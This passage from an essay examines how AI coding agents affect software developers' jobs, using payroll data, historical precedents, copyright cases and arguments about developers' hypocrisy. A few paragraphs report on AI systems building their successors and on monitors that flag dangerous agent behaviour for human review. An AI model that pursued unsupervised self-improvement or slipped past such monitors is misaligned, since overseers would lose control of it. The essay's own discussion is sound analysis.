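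The main loss in the payroll data comes from reduced hiring, which layoff announcements and notices would not capture. A company can cut its graduate intake from thirty a year to ten without announcing it or filing a notice. Some evidence suggests that layoffs matter too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims that found signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in AI-exposed jobs, but their own payroll records show no such increase among young workers.

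### Incumbents and entrants

So far, the losses in software development have fallen on people who wanted to enter the field. The number of developers over about 35 has grown since 2022, and their base pay has kept up. By contrast, when American cities replaced telephone operators with mechanical switches, the women already doing the job lost the most, while the young women who would have followed them mostly found other work.

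Much of the difference is due to speed. Each city's switchover removed most of the operators' jobs at once, too many for ordinary departures to absorb. The shortfall among coders has built up at about 3 percent a year, in a trade that had been growing by nearly 5 percent a year, so employers could make the whole adjustment by hiring less.

It is harder to tell whether the entrants shut out of these jobs found other work than it was after telephone exchanges were automated, and the early signs are worse. Young women's employment held up then. In the payroll sample, the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI employed about 57 percent of workers aged 22 to 25 in 2022. Employment at those ages fell by 11 percent in these two groups, which took about 6 percentage points off the age group's total employment. Growth in less exposed jobs offset a little over 4 of those points, so total employment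 at those ages fell by about 2 percent, while employment in the whole sample grew by 6 percent.

The new work may also be worse. Many would-be operators could become typists instead, but many of the nearest alternatives to software today, such as customer support and accounting, are also exposed to AI. Home health aides are one of the occupations where the youngest workers have gained most. The payroll figures don't follow individuals, so they can't show whether any would-be developers became aides. A graduate who took a job at a small new company, or went back to university, would not appear in them.

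The comparison with the operators also covers unequal periods. The evidence on operators extends up to ten years after the switch. The payroll data on experienced developers cover less than four years since ChatGPT, and for most of that time AI could do much less of their work than it can now. Their good fortune so far depends on employers needing to shrink more slowly than people leave. When employers need to shrink faster, incumbents are immediately at risk. Block cut more than four in ten of its staff, which no company could have managed by waiting for people to retire, and those people lost their jobs even though the country had a record number of developers.

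## Which features of AI coding tools are said to be new, and are they?

Employment in software has so far changed slowly enough that earlier trades are a fair guide. People who expect software to differ from those trades usually point to the tools. Coding agents have spread faster than power looms or dial telephones, they can do office work besides programming, they let people without a developer's training produce software, and AI companies trained them on code that developers had written. Each of these features has a precedent, though some of the precedents are not close.

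### How fast the tools have spread

Power looms and dial telephones each took decades to pass the halfway mark. Coding agents took a year or two.

| Technology | Measure | Passed one half | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power looms, Britain | Share of cotton cloth | by 1832 | about 30 years from Horrocks's patent |
| Dial telephones, United States | Share of AT&T's network | by 1940 | about 20 years |
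| Coding agents | Share of surveyed developers who use them | by April 2026 | one to two years |

The table exaggerates the difference. A developer who uses an agent once a month counts as much in a survey as one who uses it all day, whereas every yard of cloth was woven on either a hand loom or a power loom. Still, many developers use agents heavily. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, averaged 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

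Anthropic's own code allows a closer comparison with cloth because the company measures the share written by its model, Claude. Before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that went into the company's programs. By May 2026, Anthropic says, Claude wrote more than 80 percent. The power loom's share of British cotton cloth rose from 10 percent to 71 percent between 1820 and 1835, so a comparable change took about fifteen months at Anthropic and fifteen years in weaving. Most other employers are probably well behind Anthropic, which makes the tool and has a strong incentive to use it.

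Agents spread quickly because companies have little to install. Mill owners had to put up buildings and buy power looms, about 225,000 of them by 1845, and AT&T needed two or three years of preparation to switch one city to dial telephones. Developers download an agent onto computers they already have, and the expensive machinery it relies on is in data centres that all the customers share.

Earlier automation could change a single workplace overnight, as it did telephone exchanges, but it reached different workplaces years apart. An operator who lost her job in Lawrence, Massachusetts, could in principle have worked for another fifteen years in nearby Lowell. If every employer can adopt the same AI agent in the same year, a displaced developer has no late-adopting employer to move to. That would be new, and it would hurt existing developers most.

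Jobs have not disappeared nearly this fast. The number of British handloom weavers fell by about 11 percent a year between 1835 and 1845. The number of American computer programmers fell by about 6 percent a year between 2000 and 2022, before most of them had AI tools. Crane and Soto found a shortfall among coders of about 3 percent a year, measured against a rising trend. Agents have raised the number of finished releases much less than the amount of code, so an employer that adopts them quickly may still need most of its developers.

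### AI that helps to build better AI

Earlier machines improved slowly. Engineers needed about eighteen years to double the shuttle speed of the first successful power loom. METR found in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months. Shuttle speed and task length are not directly comparable, but weavers had years to see what the next loom would be able to do, while a student starting a four-year computer science degree now has to guess what AI will be able to do by graduation.

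The boldest version of the speed claim is that AI will improve faster and faster because it helps build its own successors. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that could design and develop its successor without people, and says this has not happened and is not inevitable. In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, The Decoder reports, only the supply of computing power would limit the pace of progress.

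Claude's share of Anthropic's code had reached 90 percent by the autumn of 2026, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a French report on the documents Anthropic filed before its stock-market listing. Because code is only part of the work, Anthropic also tried to measure the rest of its research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

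IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its own research and development. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person only supervises. Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work and fully autonomous in none.

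Claude rated its own contribution, and Anthropic sells Claude. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures like these from inside the company. Even if the ratings are right, they measure who does the work, and the work may not go much faster as a result. In August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

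In June Anthropic reported that its engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Under METR's simplest formula, an eightfold increase in code would double the research if coding were a third of the work (8^(1/3) = 2). If Anthropic is right that its research had not doubled, coding is less than a third of the work, or much of the extra code adds little.

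Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research and development as a whole. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

In late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). There the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much weaker definition than Anthropic's. The weaker definition removes some of the contradiction with the safety report's finding of "no significant acceleration", but the two claims are still hard to reconcile. The safety report deserves more weight because its finding is part of a formal assessment of the risk of losing control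 of AI, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview. AI companies also gain from sounding close to recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals without it.

People have long used tools to make better tools. Nineteenth-century toolmakers used lathes to cut the screws for more accurate lathes, developers write new compilers with the help of old ones, and engineers design chips on computers. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes the same disagreement among observers of AI research, some of whom expect full automation while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. For now the evidence fits the second view better, since people supervise even the 26 percent of Anthropic's work that Claude leads. But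 that share was under 1 percent six months earlier, so this judgement could soon be out of date.

### Could displaced developers still move to other work?

When one occupation shrinks, its workers depend on other occupations to hire them. Suppose six occupations need similar skills and each hires 100 people a year. A machine then leads one of them to stop hiring and dismiss 50 people. That leaves 150 more people looking for work, the 50 it dismissed and the 100 it would have hired. The other five occupations can take them all if each hires 130 people that year instead of 100.

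If the machine reaches three of the six occupations, 450 extra people need work and only three occupations are left to take them. Each would have to take 150 of them, bringing its total hires to 250. That is five times as many extra hires per occupation as when the machine reaches only one, though it has reached just three times as many occupations. Breadth could therefore turn an ordinary loss into a lasting one. It could also weaken retraining, because a course can only move people to jobs that exist.

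Handloom weavers faced a version of this problem even though the power loom did only one job, because machines had already taken over spinning. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative notes that factories created some new jobs, such as repairing power looms, but far too few. In 1820 Britain still had twice as many handloom weavers as cotton factory workers, and factory workers did not outnumber them until 1833. Displaced workers can struggle to find other work because machines have already taken over related jobs, or because those jobs aren't growing.

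Mechanisation has also affected as large a share of workers as people now fear AI will. The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to about 2 percent a century later, a drop similar in size to the International Monetary Fund's estimate that AI may affect 40 percent of jobs. But farm work declined over several generations, while factories and then offices were growing. Tractors also could not do the factory and office jobs that farmers' children took, whereas a language model can do parts of both a developer's job and a bookkeeper's.

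Office computers are a closer precedent. They took over work from typists, bookkeepers, data entry keyers and bank tellers within the same few decades, and Crane and Soto's method shows large losses in several of these occupations. But computers also created much office work, including most of the work developers do, so office workers in general still had other jobs to move to even though computers affected many occupations.

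#### What exposure figures measure

Claims about AI's breadth usually rest on estimates of exposure, which come from ratings of individual tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly use ratings, made with OpenAI's GPT-4, of which tasks a language model could do or help with. An occupation can score highly because AI could draft all its documents, even if employers value the occupation for something else. The score also doesn't measure whether anyone would buy the extra output.

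Anthropic has tried to improve on lists of exposed tasks by counting how often its model, Claude, succeeds at them. Claude fails more often on tasks that would take a person longer, so an occupation made up of long tasks is less exposed than a list of its tasks suggests. After this adjustment, and with more weight on the most important tasks, Claude could still do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. Keyers do routine work for modest pay and database architects are highly paid specialists, so neither low pay nor expertise protects an occupation from exposure. Displaced developers might also look for work as database architects.

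People already use coding agents well beyond software. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions that produced data analysis or written documents rose from about 10 to 20 percent. Among users outside software, the fastest-growing groups were managers, salespeople and lawyers. These people use the tool for their own work, so the growth doesn't mean they are losing jobs, but an employer that learns to do without some of its developers will know how to try the same thing in its legal department.

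The payroll data don't show alternative jobs disappearing for workers as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample. An experienced developer who loses a job is therefore looking for another while employment in exposed occupations is still growing, though slowly.

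Prospects are worse for people in their early twenties, as employers in exposed occupations are hiring fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that women are, on average, more exposed to AI than men. Breadth may therefore matter more for a young woman entering office work than for the typical developer.

Unlike handloom weavers, software developers can do the same job in a different industry. Narayanan and Kapoor say that most software engineers already work for companies that don't sell software, and they think the share may rise. They mention investors who buy dental practices and accounting firms and send in engineers to rebuild them around AI, though they say this may turn out to be hype.

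Breadth is a stronger candidate for a difference in kind than speed, because a single product can now do some of the work in almost every office occupation. So far, employers have used it in ways that slow entry to many occupations at once. That is serious for graduates, but the claim predicts that displaced workers will generally be unable to move to other occupations, and that has not happened yet.

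### Looms, software and expert judgement

According to joaoabbottgribben, looms are a poor comparison for coding agents, largely because software needs more upkeep than cloth. Cloth may need a patch or a wash, but a payment system needs attention whenever a library it relies on changes or someone finds a fault, even at night. Unlike a tear in a curtain, a fault in the software that runs hospital records or power grids can also set off others.

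People used to have to learn to write working code before they could do much harm with it, and most learned some caution along the way. Coding agents remove that barrier, so joaoabbottgribben thinks companies may need skilled people more than before, to catch harmful code that unskilled people produce.

The evidence from "vibe coding" supports this. The term means telling an agent what to make and accepting the result without reading the code. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of records from open-source developers who agreed to take part. In it, vibe-coded changes introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of changes people wrote alone. Professional developers mostly supervise their agents instead, and find it tiring. The developer Simon Willison has said it leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning.

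The poor quality of substitutes did not always protect earlier trades, however. The Nottinghamshire knitters were right that "cut-up" stockings were worse than proper ones, and employers sold them anyway. Customers could see a cheap stocking come apart at the seam, but very few can see a security weakness in software, so they may go on buying bad software for longer than they bought bad stockings. Skilled judgement keeps its price only where somebody pays for better quality, as banks and hospitals must because regulators and courts hold them responsible.

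#### Who gains from the tools

A machine that replaces skill should help the least skilled people most, and early AI coding tools did. joaoabbottgribben cites trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which developers with access to AI completed about 26 percent more tasks and newcomers gained the most. Those trials tested autocomplete, which supplies the next few lines of code, and beginners are less likely than experts to know those lines already.

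With agents, the advantage has moved towards people who know what they want. Anthropic found that novices succeeded less often and recovered less often from trouble. Among sessions that ran into errors or failed tests, 4 percent of novices' sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 15 percent of experts'. Novices gave up without any code in 19 percent of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for other users. The agent took about twelve actions per instruction from an expert and about five per instruction from a novice.

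This is less encouraging for developers than it may seem, because Anthropic rates expertise by task. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell the agent exactly which rules a script must enforce and notice a mistake at the end of the month. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner. Most of the benefit comes from a working knowledge of the problem, and deep mastery adds little.

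The success rate of people in software occupations stayed about five points above that of other users throughout the seven months of data. Managers did slightly better than software engineers. This may be because directing an agent resembles directing staff, or because managers are more likely to type that they are satisfied, which the measure counts as evidence of success. Anthropic can't observe whether anyone used the code afterwards, so the figures don't cover the long-term maintenance that joaoabbottgribben's argument depends on.

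Skilled users thus get more from the tools, but accountants and managers already have much of the skill involved. In this respect developers are much like the weavers, who knew how to make cloth and gained little from merchants' continuing need for people who knew which cloth would sell.

#### How many experts does upkeep need?

The need for maintenance doesn't settle how many developers will have work. Mills hired mechanics to repair power looms, but a few mechanics kept many looms running. Even joaoabbottgribben thinks developers might one day become "fixers of the last resort", highly skilled but uncertain in number.

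Agents may also reduce repair work. The share of Claude Code sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33 percent to 19 percent between October 2025 and April 2026. The agents may have made fewer mistakes, or corrected more of them without being asked. Reports from 2024 that AI made software less stable and filled it with duplicated code describe much weaker tools.

Software companies can already monitor a lot of automated work with few people. Anthropic said in September that its agents had made more than a billion decisions in a month, according to IT之家. Each week, automatic monitors flagged about 100,000 records and sent only the 50 or so most serious to human reviewers. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour rather than bugs, but a company could organise code review the same way.

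AI coding agents have taken over progressively more senior work, whereas better looms only did the same work faster. Anthropic describes how its own employees advance from fixing an export button that someone else has reported as broken, to finding out why a network slows down, to deciding what a team should build next quarter. A couple of years ago agents could manage only the first kind of task, and they now do much of the second. If they also did the third, expert judgement would lose its value along with manual skill, something no earlier machine has done to a trade. So far, people make most of the decisions about what to build.

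### Tools made from developers' own code

The language model in a coding agent first learns to predict the next piece of text in a collection that includes much of the code developers have published on sites such as GitHub. Its makers then train it on programming problems, reinforcing whatever leads to code that passes the tests. Some of the agent's ability therefore comes from practice, although many of the practice problems are also bugs that open-source developers found and fixed.

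The strongest complaint is that developers unknowingly built their own replacement. They published code to help one another, companies trained AI on it without asking, and the resulting tools now compete with them. AI has also damaged some of the places where developers shared their knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Stack Overflow, a site where developers answered one another's questions, which laid off staff after AI reduced demand for it.

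#### The machinist's tape

Engineers have copied a worker's skill directly before. In the late 1940s General Electric developed a system called record-playback for machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. A skilled machinist made one part by hand while the system recorded the tool's movements on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape made the tool repeat those movements and produce the part again. Kurt Vonnegut, who worked for the company at the time, used the idea in his novel *Player Piano* (1952), in which engineers record a master machinist's movements and no longer need him.

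Record-playback lost to numerical control, in which an engineer or programmer worked out the movements from a drawing instead of recording them from a machinist. The historian David Noble argues in *Forces of Production* (1984) that managers and the US Air Force, which paid for numerical control, wanted to move control from the shop floor to the office. The Air Force also had a technical reason, because it needed aircraft parts with curved surfaces that nobody could cut accurately by hand. Either way, machinists lost more from the system that ignored their skill than from the one that copied it, so automation does not have to copy workers directly to harm their jobs.

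A tape held one machinist's way of making one part, and a new part needed a new recording. A language model trained on the work of millions of people can write a program that none of them wrote. The machinist also knew about the recording, whereas most developers learned about the training after it had happened.

#### The musicians who stopped recording

Musicians made the same complaint about records in the 1940s. Sound films had put thousands of theatre musicians out of work around 1930, and radio stations and jukeboxes then played records in place of live bands. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, said that musicians were the only workers who made the machine that destroyed them, and gave the contrasting example of the iceman, who had not built the refrigerator.

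On 1 August 1942 the union's members stopped making records. For a while the companies relied on stockpiles and old recordings. One old recording, a 1939 song by Frank Sinatra with Harry James's band, had sold poorly when it was new but became a hit in 1943. Singers, who were not in the union, recorded with choirs instead of bands. Decca gave in that autumn, but Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944, after Petrillo had refused President Roosevelt's request to end the ban.

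The companies agreed to pay the union a royalty on each new record, from a quarter of a cent to five cents depending on the price. The money went into a fund that hired unemployed musicians to give free concerts, not to the musicians on the record. People received help because they had lost work to records, whether or not they had ever made one. A 1947 law stopped unions from running such funds, and after a second recording ban in 1948 an independent trustee took over.

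The musicians' bargaining power came from the companies' need for new songs. A company that trains AI also needs new code, since programming languages and libraries change, but it already has several decades of code, and its models can practise on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Developers have no union that could stop the supply of new code. They generally publish code for other developers, and could hardly keep it from AI companies without keeping it from each other.

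Petrillo's claim that his members' situation was unique now looks wrong, and developers who call their own situation unique are repeating it. AI coding tools are new in combining scale with the lack of any agreement with developers. Musicians came to a studio and accepted a fee for a recording, even if they disliked what stations later did with it.

#### Licences and lawsuits

Developers had released their code under open-source licences, which let anyone use, change and share a program on certain terms. The MIT licence, one of the most common, requires people who copy the code to keep the author's copyright notice. The GNU General Public License also requires anyone who distributes a program built from the code to release that program on the same terms. When a developer uses an ordinary library, the notice comes with it. An agent produces code with no record of whose work it learned from,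 and the people who wrote the licences had not thought of this case.

The main test of these terms is a lawsuit over GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding tool. In November 2022 anonymous developers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft and OpenAI in California. They argued that Copilot broke the licences and a federal law against removing copyright information by reproducing licensed code without the required notices. They did not claim ordinary copyright infringement.

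GitHub had estimated that about 1 percent of Copilot's suggestions might contain a passage of more than about 150 characters that matched its training code. In 2024 the judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed the claims under the federal law because the developers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their own work. He let the claim for breach of the licences continue, and then allowed the developers to appeal the question of identical copies before any trial. Because the case is about what Copilot outputs, it may never decide whether training on the code needed permission.

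That question falls under fair use, the American rule that people may copy protected work without permission for some purposes. Courts consider, among other things, whether the new use has a different purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) summarises the rulings so far. In June 2025 two California judges ruled for AI companies that had trained on books, though one judge said such copying would often be illegal. Anthropic, one of the two companies, settled separate claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

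On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that ROSS Intelligence did not make fair use of case summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, when it trained a rival AI search tool on them. The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so the ruling leaves open whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance (2026) in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

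None of these rulings was about code, and their arguments don't easily apply to it. ROSS built a direct competitor to the service it copied from. A coding agent rarely replaces one particular library, and an open-source author who charges nothing has no sales to lose. The agent competes with the author's labour, but copyright protects the market for a work, not the demand for its author.

Ownership is another obstacle. Code that American developers write as part of their jobs normally belongs to their employers, so if a court ordered AI companies to pay for private code, the money would go to those employers, some of which are hiring fewer developers. Open-source authors often hold the copyright to their code, but many of them are not losing work, and many of the graduates who can't find work have published almost no code. A royalty like the musicians' could reach those graduates, and the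 record companies agreed to pay the musicians without any court finding that they had broken the law.

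## Does having automated other people's jobs weaken developers' complaint?

Critics tell developers that they have spent their careers putting other people out of work, which nobody could have said to Petrillo's musicians. Many of these critics are developers themselves. Thomas Ptacek, who has written software professionally since the mid-1990s, says it in a few angry lines of *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*. *The loom-maker's luddism* makes the case at length. Its writer thinks developers are wrong to see themselves as the Luddites, because developers have always made the looms.

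Written out as an argument, the charge has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers earn their living by writing software that does other people's jobs.
2. Developers accepted this, and welcomed tools that automated parts of their own work too.
3. AI coding tools now do to developers what developers' software did to others.
4. People who accept a practice while it harms others cannot consistently object when it harms them.
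5. So developers who condemn AI for taking their jobs are hypocrites, and nobody needs to take their complaint seriously.

Ptacek thinks AI may displace many developers and that things "could get a lot worse for us", but he claims only that developers can't take the moral high ground about it. The other essay goes further and concludes that the moral language is a cover for self-interest.

### The strongest points against developers

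Ptacek asks his readers when they last talked to a travel agent, a floor broker (who traded shares in person at an exchange), a record shop clerk or a darkroom technician. *The loom-maker's luddism* adds the filing clerk, and describes most software as a database that does what filing cabinets, forms and the people who managed them used to do. Why, then, was it acceptable to automate the filing clerk but not the junior developer?

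The same writer finds it "perfectly understandable" that developers resist AI simply to protect their income, but objects to presenting this as a moral struggle on everyone's behalf. Keeping developers scarce would make software more expensive for customers and the trade harder for would-be developers to enter.

To show what customers stand to lose, the essay compares the labour in a medieval shirt with that in a modern T-shirt. The historian Eve Fisher estimates that the medieval shirt took 500 hours of spinning, 72 of weaving and 7 of sewing, which would cost about $4,200 at the American minimum wage. A modern T-shirt takes at most 12 minutes of sewing, or $1.45 at the same wage, and machines do nearly everything else. The comparison is loose, since a T-shirt isn't woven and Fisher's spinning figure is partly a guess, but better measurements would hardly change the conclusion.

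How much society gains from a machine doesn't settle how to divide the gain. Cheaper shirts were a good reason not to stop the spinning machines permanently, but a poor reason to leave the hand spinners without help. The more buyers saved on cloth, the more easily they could have paid something to the people who lost their work.

The essayist writes from personal hardship. A disability forced them out of college before they earned a degree, and despite more than a decade of study and personal projects, they could not find a software job after AI coding tools arrived. They now pack meat at a grocery store for 35 hours a week and walk half an hour each way.

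### How much software replaces workers?

The premise that software replaces people is well supported. The pseudonymous columnist Kode Vicious, in *Is There Another System?*, defines computer science as the study of what can be automated. Third Bit's *When the Algorithm Comes for You* lists routine clerical work among the things computers mostly eliminated, and adds that the new jobs were not in the same places and did not reach everyone who needed one.

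It is much harder to tell what share of all software automates people's jobs. Economists have measured what computers did to particular occupations, but we can't work out from that how many programs replaced somebody. The share also depends on what we count. *The loom-maker's luddism* counts a program as automation if people once did the same kind of work by hand, and nearly all business software passes that test. A stricter test is whether anyone lost paid work to the program, or would have got paid work without it.

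If a payment network handles 100 million card payments a day and a clerk needs five minutes to check one for fraud, checking them all by hand would take about a million clerks working eight-hour days. No bank ever employed that many or would have. Most of the work done by a program that checks these payments is therefore new, even if the program also replaced a few hundred clerks. The essay accepts that computers made some work of this kind possible, but argues that most software does not do such work.

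Developers also spend much of their time replacing older software. A developer who moves a company's accounts from a program written in 1998 to a newer one puts no bookkeeper out of work, because the old program had already done so. Developers also share responsibility for job losses with the employers who ordered the software and then decided whether to retrain or dismiss their staff. Developers as a group have automated other people's jobs, but one developer may have displaced hundreds of people and another nobody.

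### What did developers accept?

*Software Engineers and Automation* (2015), a developer's blog post, shows the attitude that critics have in mind. Its writer expected self-driving trucks to replace truck drivers, as automatic exchanges had replaced switchboard operators, because technology can't make a driver a hundred times as productive. The writer thought software engineers would be safe because better tools could still multiply their output, and people would want all the extra software. The writer also asked whether this was rationalisation, and answered "Maybe!"

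The post is not hypocritical, because it applies one rule, similar to the elasticity rule, to both truck drivers and developers, and for a decade that rule was right about developers. But it also happened to imply that the person applying it would not be replaced. If demand for software stopped keeping up with productivity, the same rule would imply that machines will replace developers too, and anyone applying it consistently would have to accept that as calmly as the replacement of truck drivers.

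Dash suggests that many developers were comfortable automating other people's jobs because they side with management, having learned to think of themselves as future founders. But we can't know from a handful of essays what millions of developers thought about travel agents, or whether they thought about them at all.

*The loom-maker's luddism* lists many tools developers built that reduced the need for developers, such as libraries that let one team write an app for several kinds of computer when a company would once have hired a specialist team for each. Ptacek points out that companies used to pay good money for databases, which open-source developers now give away. The critics ask why nobody complained then. Some people did, including the early programmers whom Backus compared to a priesthood, but most developers had little reason to, since there were more jobs after each new tool than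 before. Their welcome for these tools is therefore weak evidence of whether they ever accepted, as a principle, tools that would leave fewer of them in work.

This history helps developers in one way, because most of them automated their own work as well as other people's. Someone who automated other people's work while fiercely protecting their own would clearly be a hypocrite.

### Is it the same treatment?

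AI coding tools affect developers' jobs as booking websites affected travel agents' jobs. But some developers also complain that AI companies trained models on their code without asking. Developers did not build booking websites by training them on recordings of travel agents at work, so they did not do the same to those agents.

Ptacek also writes that no profession has shown more contempt for intellectual property than developers, who run piracy networks and oppose any protection that inconveniences a media-sharing site. He has no patience with people who treat films and music as common property but worry about the licence on a fragment of code.

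Ludicity's *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI* is the fullest published reply. Ludicity concedes that many developers like piracy and argue for it in bad faith, but says that hardly anyone holds consistent moral views, and that developers' bad arguments don't make it acceptable for enormous companies to take billions of dollars from working people. In Ludicity's view, Ptacek should be telling Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to shove it, not someone who has spent a lifetime maintaining Postgres, a free database that much of the economy relies on.

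Ludicity doesn't address the passage about travel agents, but the reply also applies to it, because a developer's past conduct can't justify what a different party does now. The reply is weaker as a defence of the developers themselves, because everybody's inconsistency excuses an occasional lapse more than it excuses a habit of caring about ownership only when the property is one's own.

Some developers escape the accusation by agreeing with the AI companies. In *GenAI Criticism and Moral Quandaries*, Ronacher (2025) thinks that copyright lasts too long, that collecting material from the web is beneficial, and that sharing knowledge is good for humanity, a belief that first drew Ronacher to open source. A developer who applies this view to both films and code is consistent, and has no complaint about the training.

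### Can a trade be a hypocrite?

Critics of the complaint usually write about developers as "we". Ptacek calls software "a field premised on" automation, and *The loom-maker's luddism* describes a trade that applied historical forces to everyone else. But it is hard to hold a trade responsible the way we hold a company responsible. A company has people who decide on its behalf, and it remains bound by their decisions after they leave. Developers have no membership list and no vote, and nobody asked them collectively whether to automate travel agents. Because they have hardly ever organised, nobody could have refused the work on behalf of the whole trade, and they have little power to protect their jobs now.

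Social position can also connect people with their predecessors. In *A troubled inheritance*, Garner and Godman (2024) describe the political theorist Alasia Nuti's account, in which people can be the "structural descendants" of past victims without being related to them. They would have suffered the same injustice if they had been alive at the time, and that injustice continues today in a new form. Nuti applies the same reasoning to groups that benefited.

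The account is about injustice, so a critic who applies it to a developer hired this year must show that replacing the travel agent was unjust, not only that anyone who held the same job in 1998 might well have written the booking website. If the replacement was not unjust, today's developers inherit no guilt from it. Ptacek and *The loom-maker's luddism* can hardly argue that it was unjust, because both treat automation as normal or even desirable.

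The remaining objection is that developers are inconsistent, but nobody can inherit inconsistency either. A person is inconsistent only if they hold two conflicting attitudes, and a 22-year-old graduate who has never had an opinion about automating travel agents' jobs holds at most one. The graduate may have chosen software for its high pay, and so hoped to profit from automation, but anyone who books a cheap flight online profits from it too.

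People do blame groups for what earlier members did. In *When the Specter of the Past Haunts Current Groups*, Vallabha, Doriscar and Brandt (2024) set out to explain why people do this for wrongs such as slavery and genocide, whose perpetrators are dead. But a judgement isn't fair just because many people make it, and losing a filing job is very different from slavery. In the case of AI, blame for past automation would also fall on the wrong people, because payroll records so far show job losses mainly among workers in their early twenties, few of whom can have automated anyone's job.

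### Losing the right to criticise

Suppose the charge does fit a developer who spent ten years writing booking software, shrugged when travel agents lost their jobs, and now says that an employer is wicked to replace developers with AI. The employer might naturally answer, "Look who's talking." This raises what philosophers call a question of standing, whether a particular person is in a position to blame another.

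G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006) opens with an Israeli ambassador telling BBC radio that nothing can justify deliberately targeting civilians. Cohen asks who is in a position to condemn terrorists, which he treats as a separate question from whether terrorism is wrong. People accused of something can deny that they did it, argue that it was justified, or try to discredit the accuser, but discrediting the accuser doesn't defend the act.

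Cohen distinguishes two ways of discrediting an accuser. One can say that the accuser has done the same or worse, or that the accuser is involved in the act they condemn. Developers can face both replies. An employer can tell a developer who wrote a booking website that they did the same to travel agents. An engineer who helped build a coding agent and then lost a job to it can be told that they were involved in their own displacement. But it would be perverse to say that to a volunteer whose published code the AI company used without asking.

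R. Jay Wallace argues that hypocrisy offends people so much because hypocrites treat other people's interests as less important than their own. Everyone has an interest in avoiding criticism, and anyone who blames others takes on a commitment to examine their own conduct just as critically. Hypocrites expose others to criticism while sparing themselves. In this example, the developer wrongs the employer by condemning them for replacing people without ever having faced up to doing the same to travel agents.

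Having automated other people's jobs may be a good reason for a developer to stop lecturing, but it doesn't affect whether the employer acted badly. If it is wrong to dismiss people without notice or help, a travel agent who made the same complaint would be right, and so is the developer, because the facts about the employer are the same in both cases.

In his essay, Ptacek makes an exception for art, music and writing, and calls AI's threat to visual artists "probably" unfair. Illustrators haven't spent decades automating other people's jobs. But if it is unfair for a company to train a model on illustrators' work and then sell a cheap substitute for it, the fact that developers have automated other people's jobs can't make it fair to do the same with code. Ptacek could reply that art is different in kind from code, as Ronacher believes, but that argument would depend on the nature of the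 work and not on what developers had done. Ludicity finds the exception odd because language models are better at writing prose than at writing programs.

Philosophers disagree about why standing to blame matters. On Wallace's account, hypocrites wrong the people they blame. *why does possessing standing to blame matter* presents an alternative in which hypocrisy is mainly a clue that an accusation may be inaccurate or out of proportion. We often can't judge that directly, but we can check the accuser's record. On this view, the charge of hypocrisy against developers is modestly useful. If someone called it progress when clerks lost their jobs and now calls AI a catastrophe, one of the two descriptions is probably exaggerated. But the clue adds little where payroll records or court rulings can test a complaint directly.

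Developers' standing also matters only when they blame someone. The Google employees who petitioned for guaranteed severance pay were asking for a term of employment, which people can negotiate even if they have automated other people's jobs. Nor does that history undermine developers' other objections to AI. In *I Think I’m Done Thinking About genAI For Now*, Glyph complains that essays attacking AI's critics, which Glyph doesn't name, leave out whole categories of objection, such as climate impact and disinformation. Glyph also lists cheating in schools, the loss of privacy and the stress that panicking managers cause.

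### Developers who accept part of the charge

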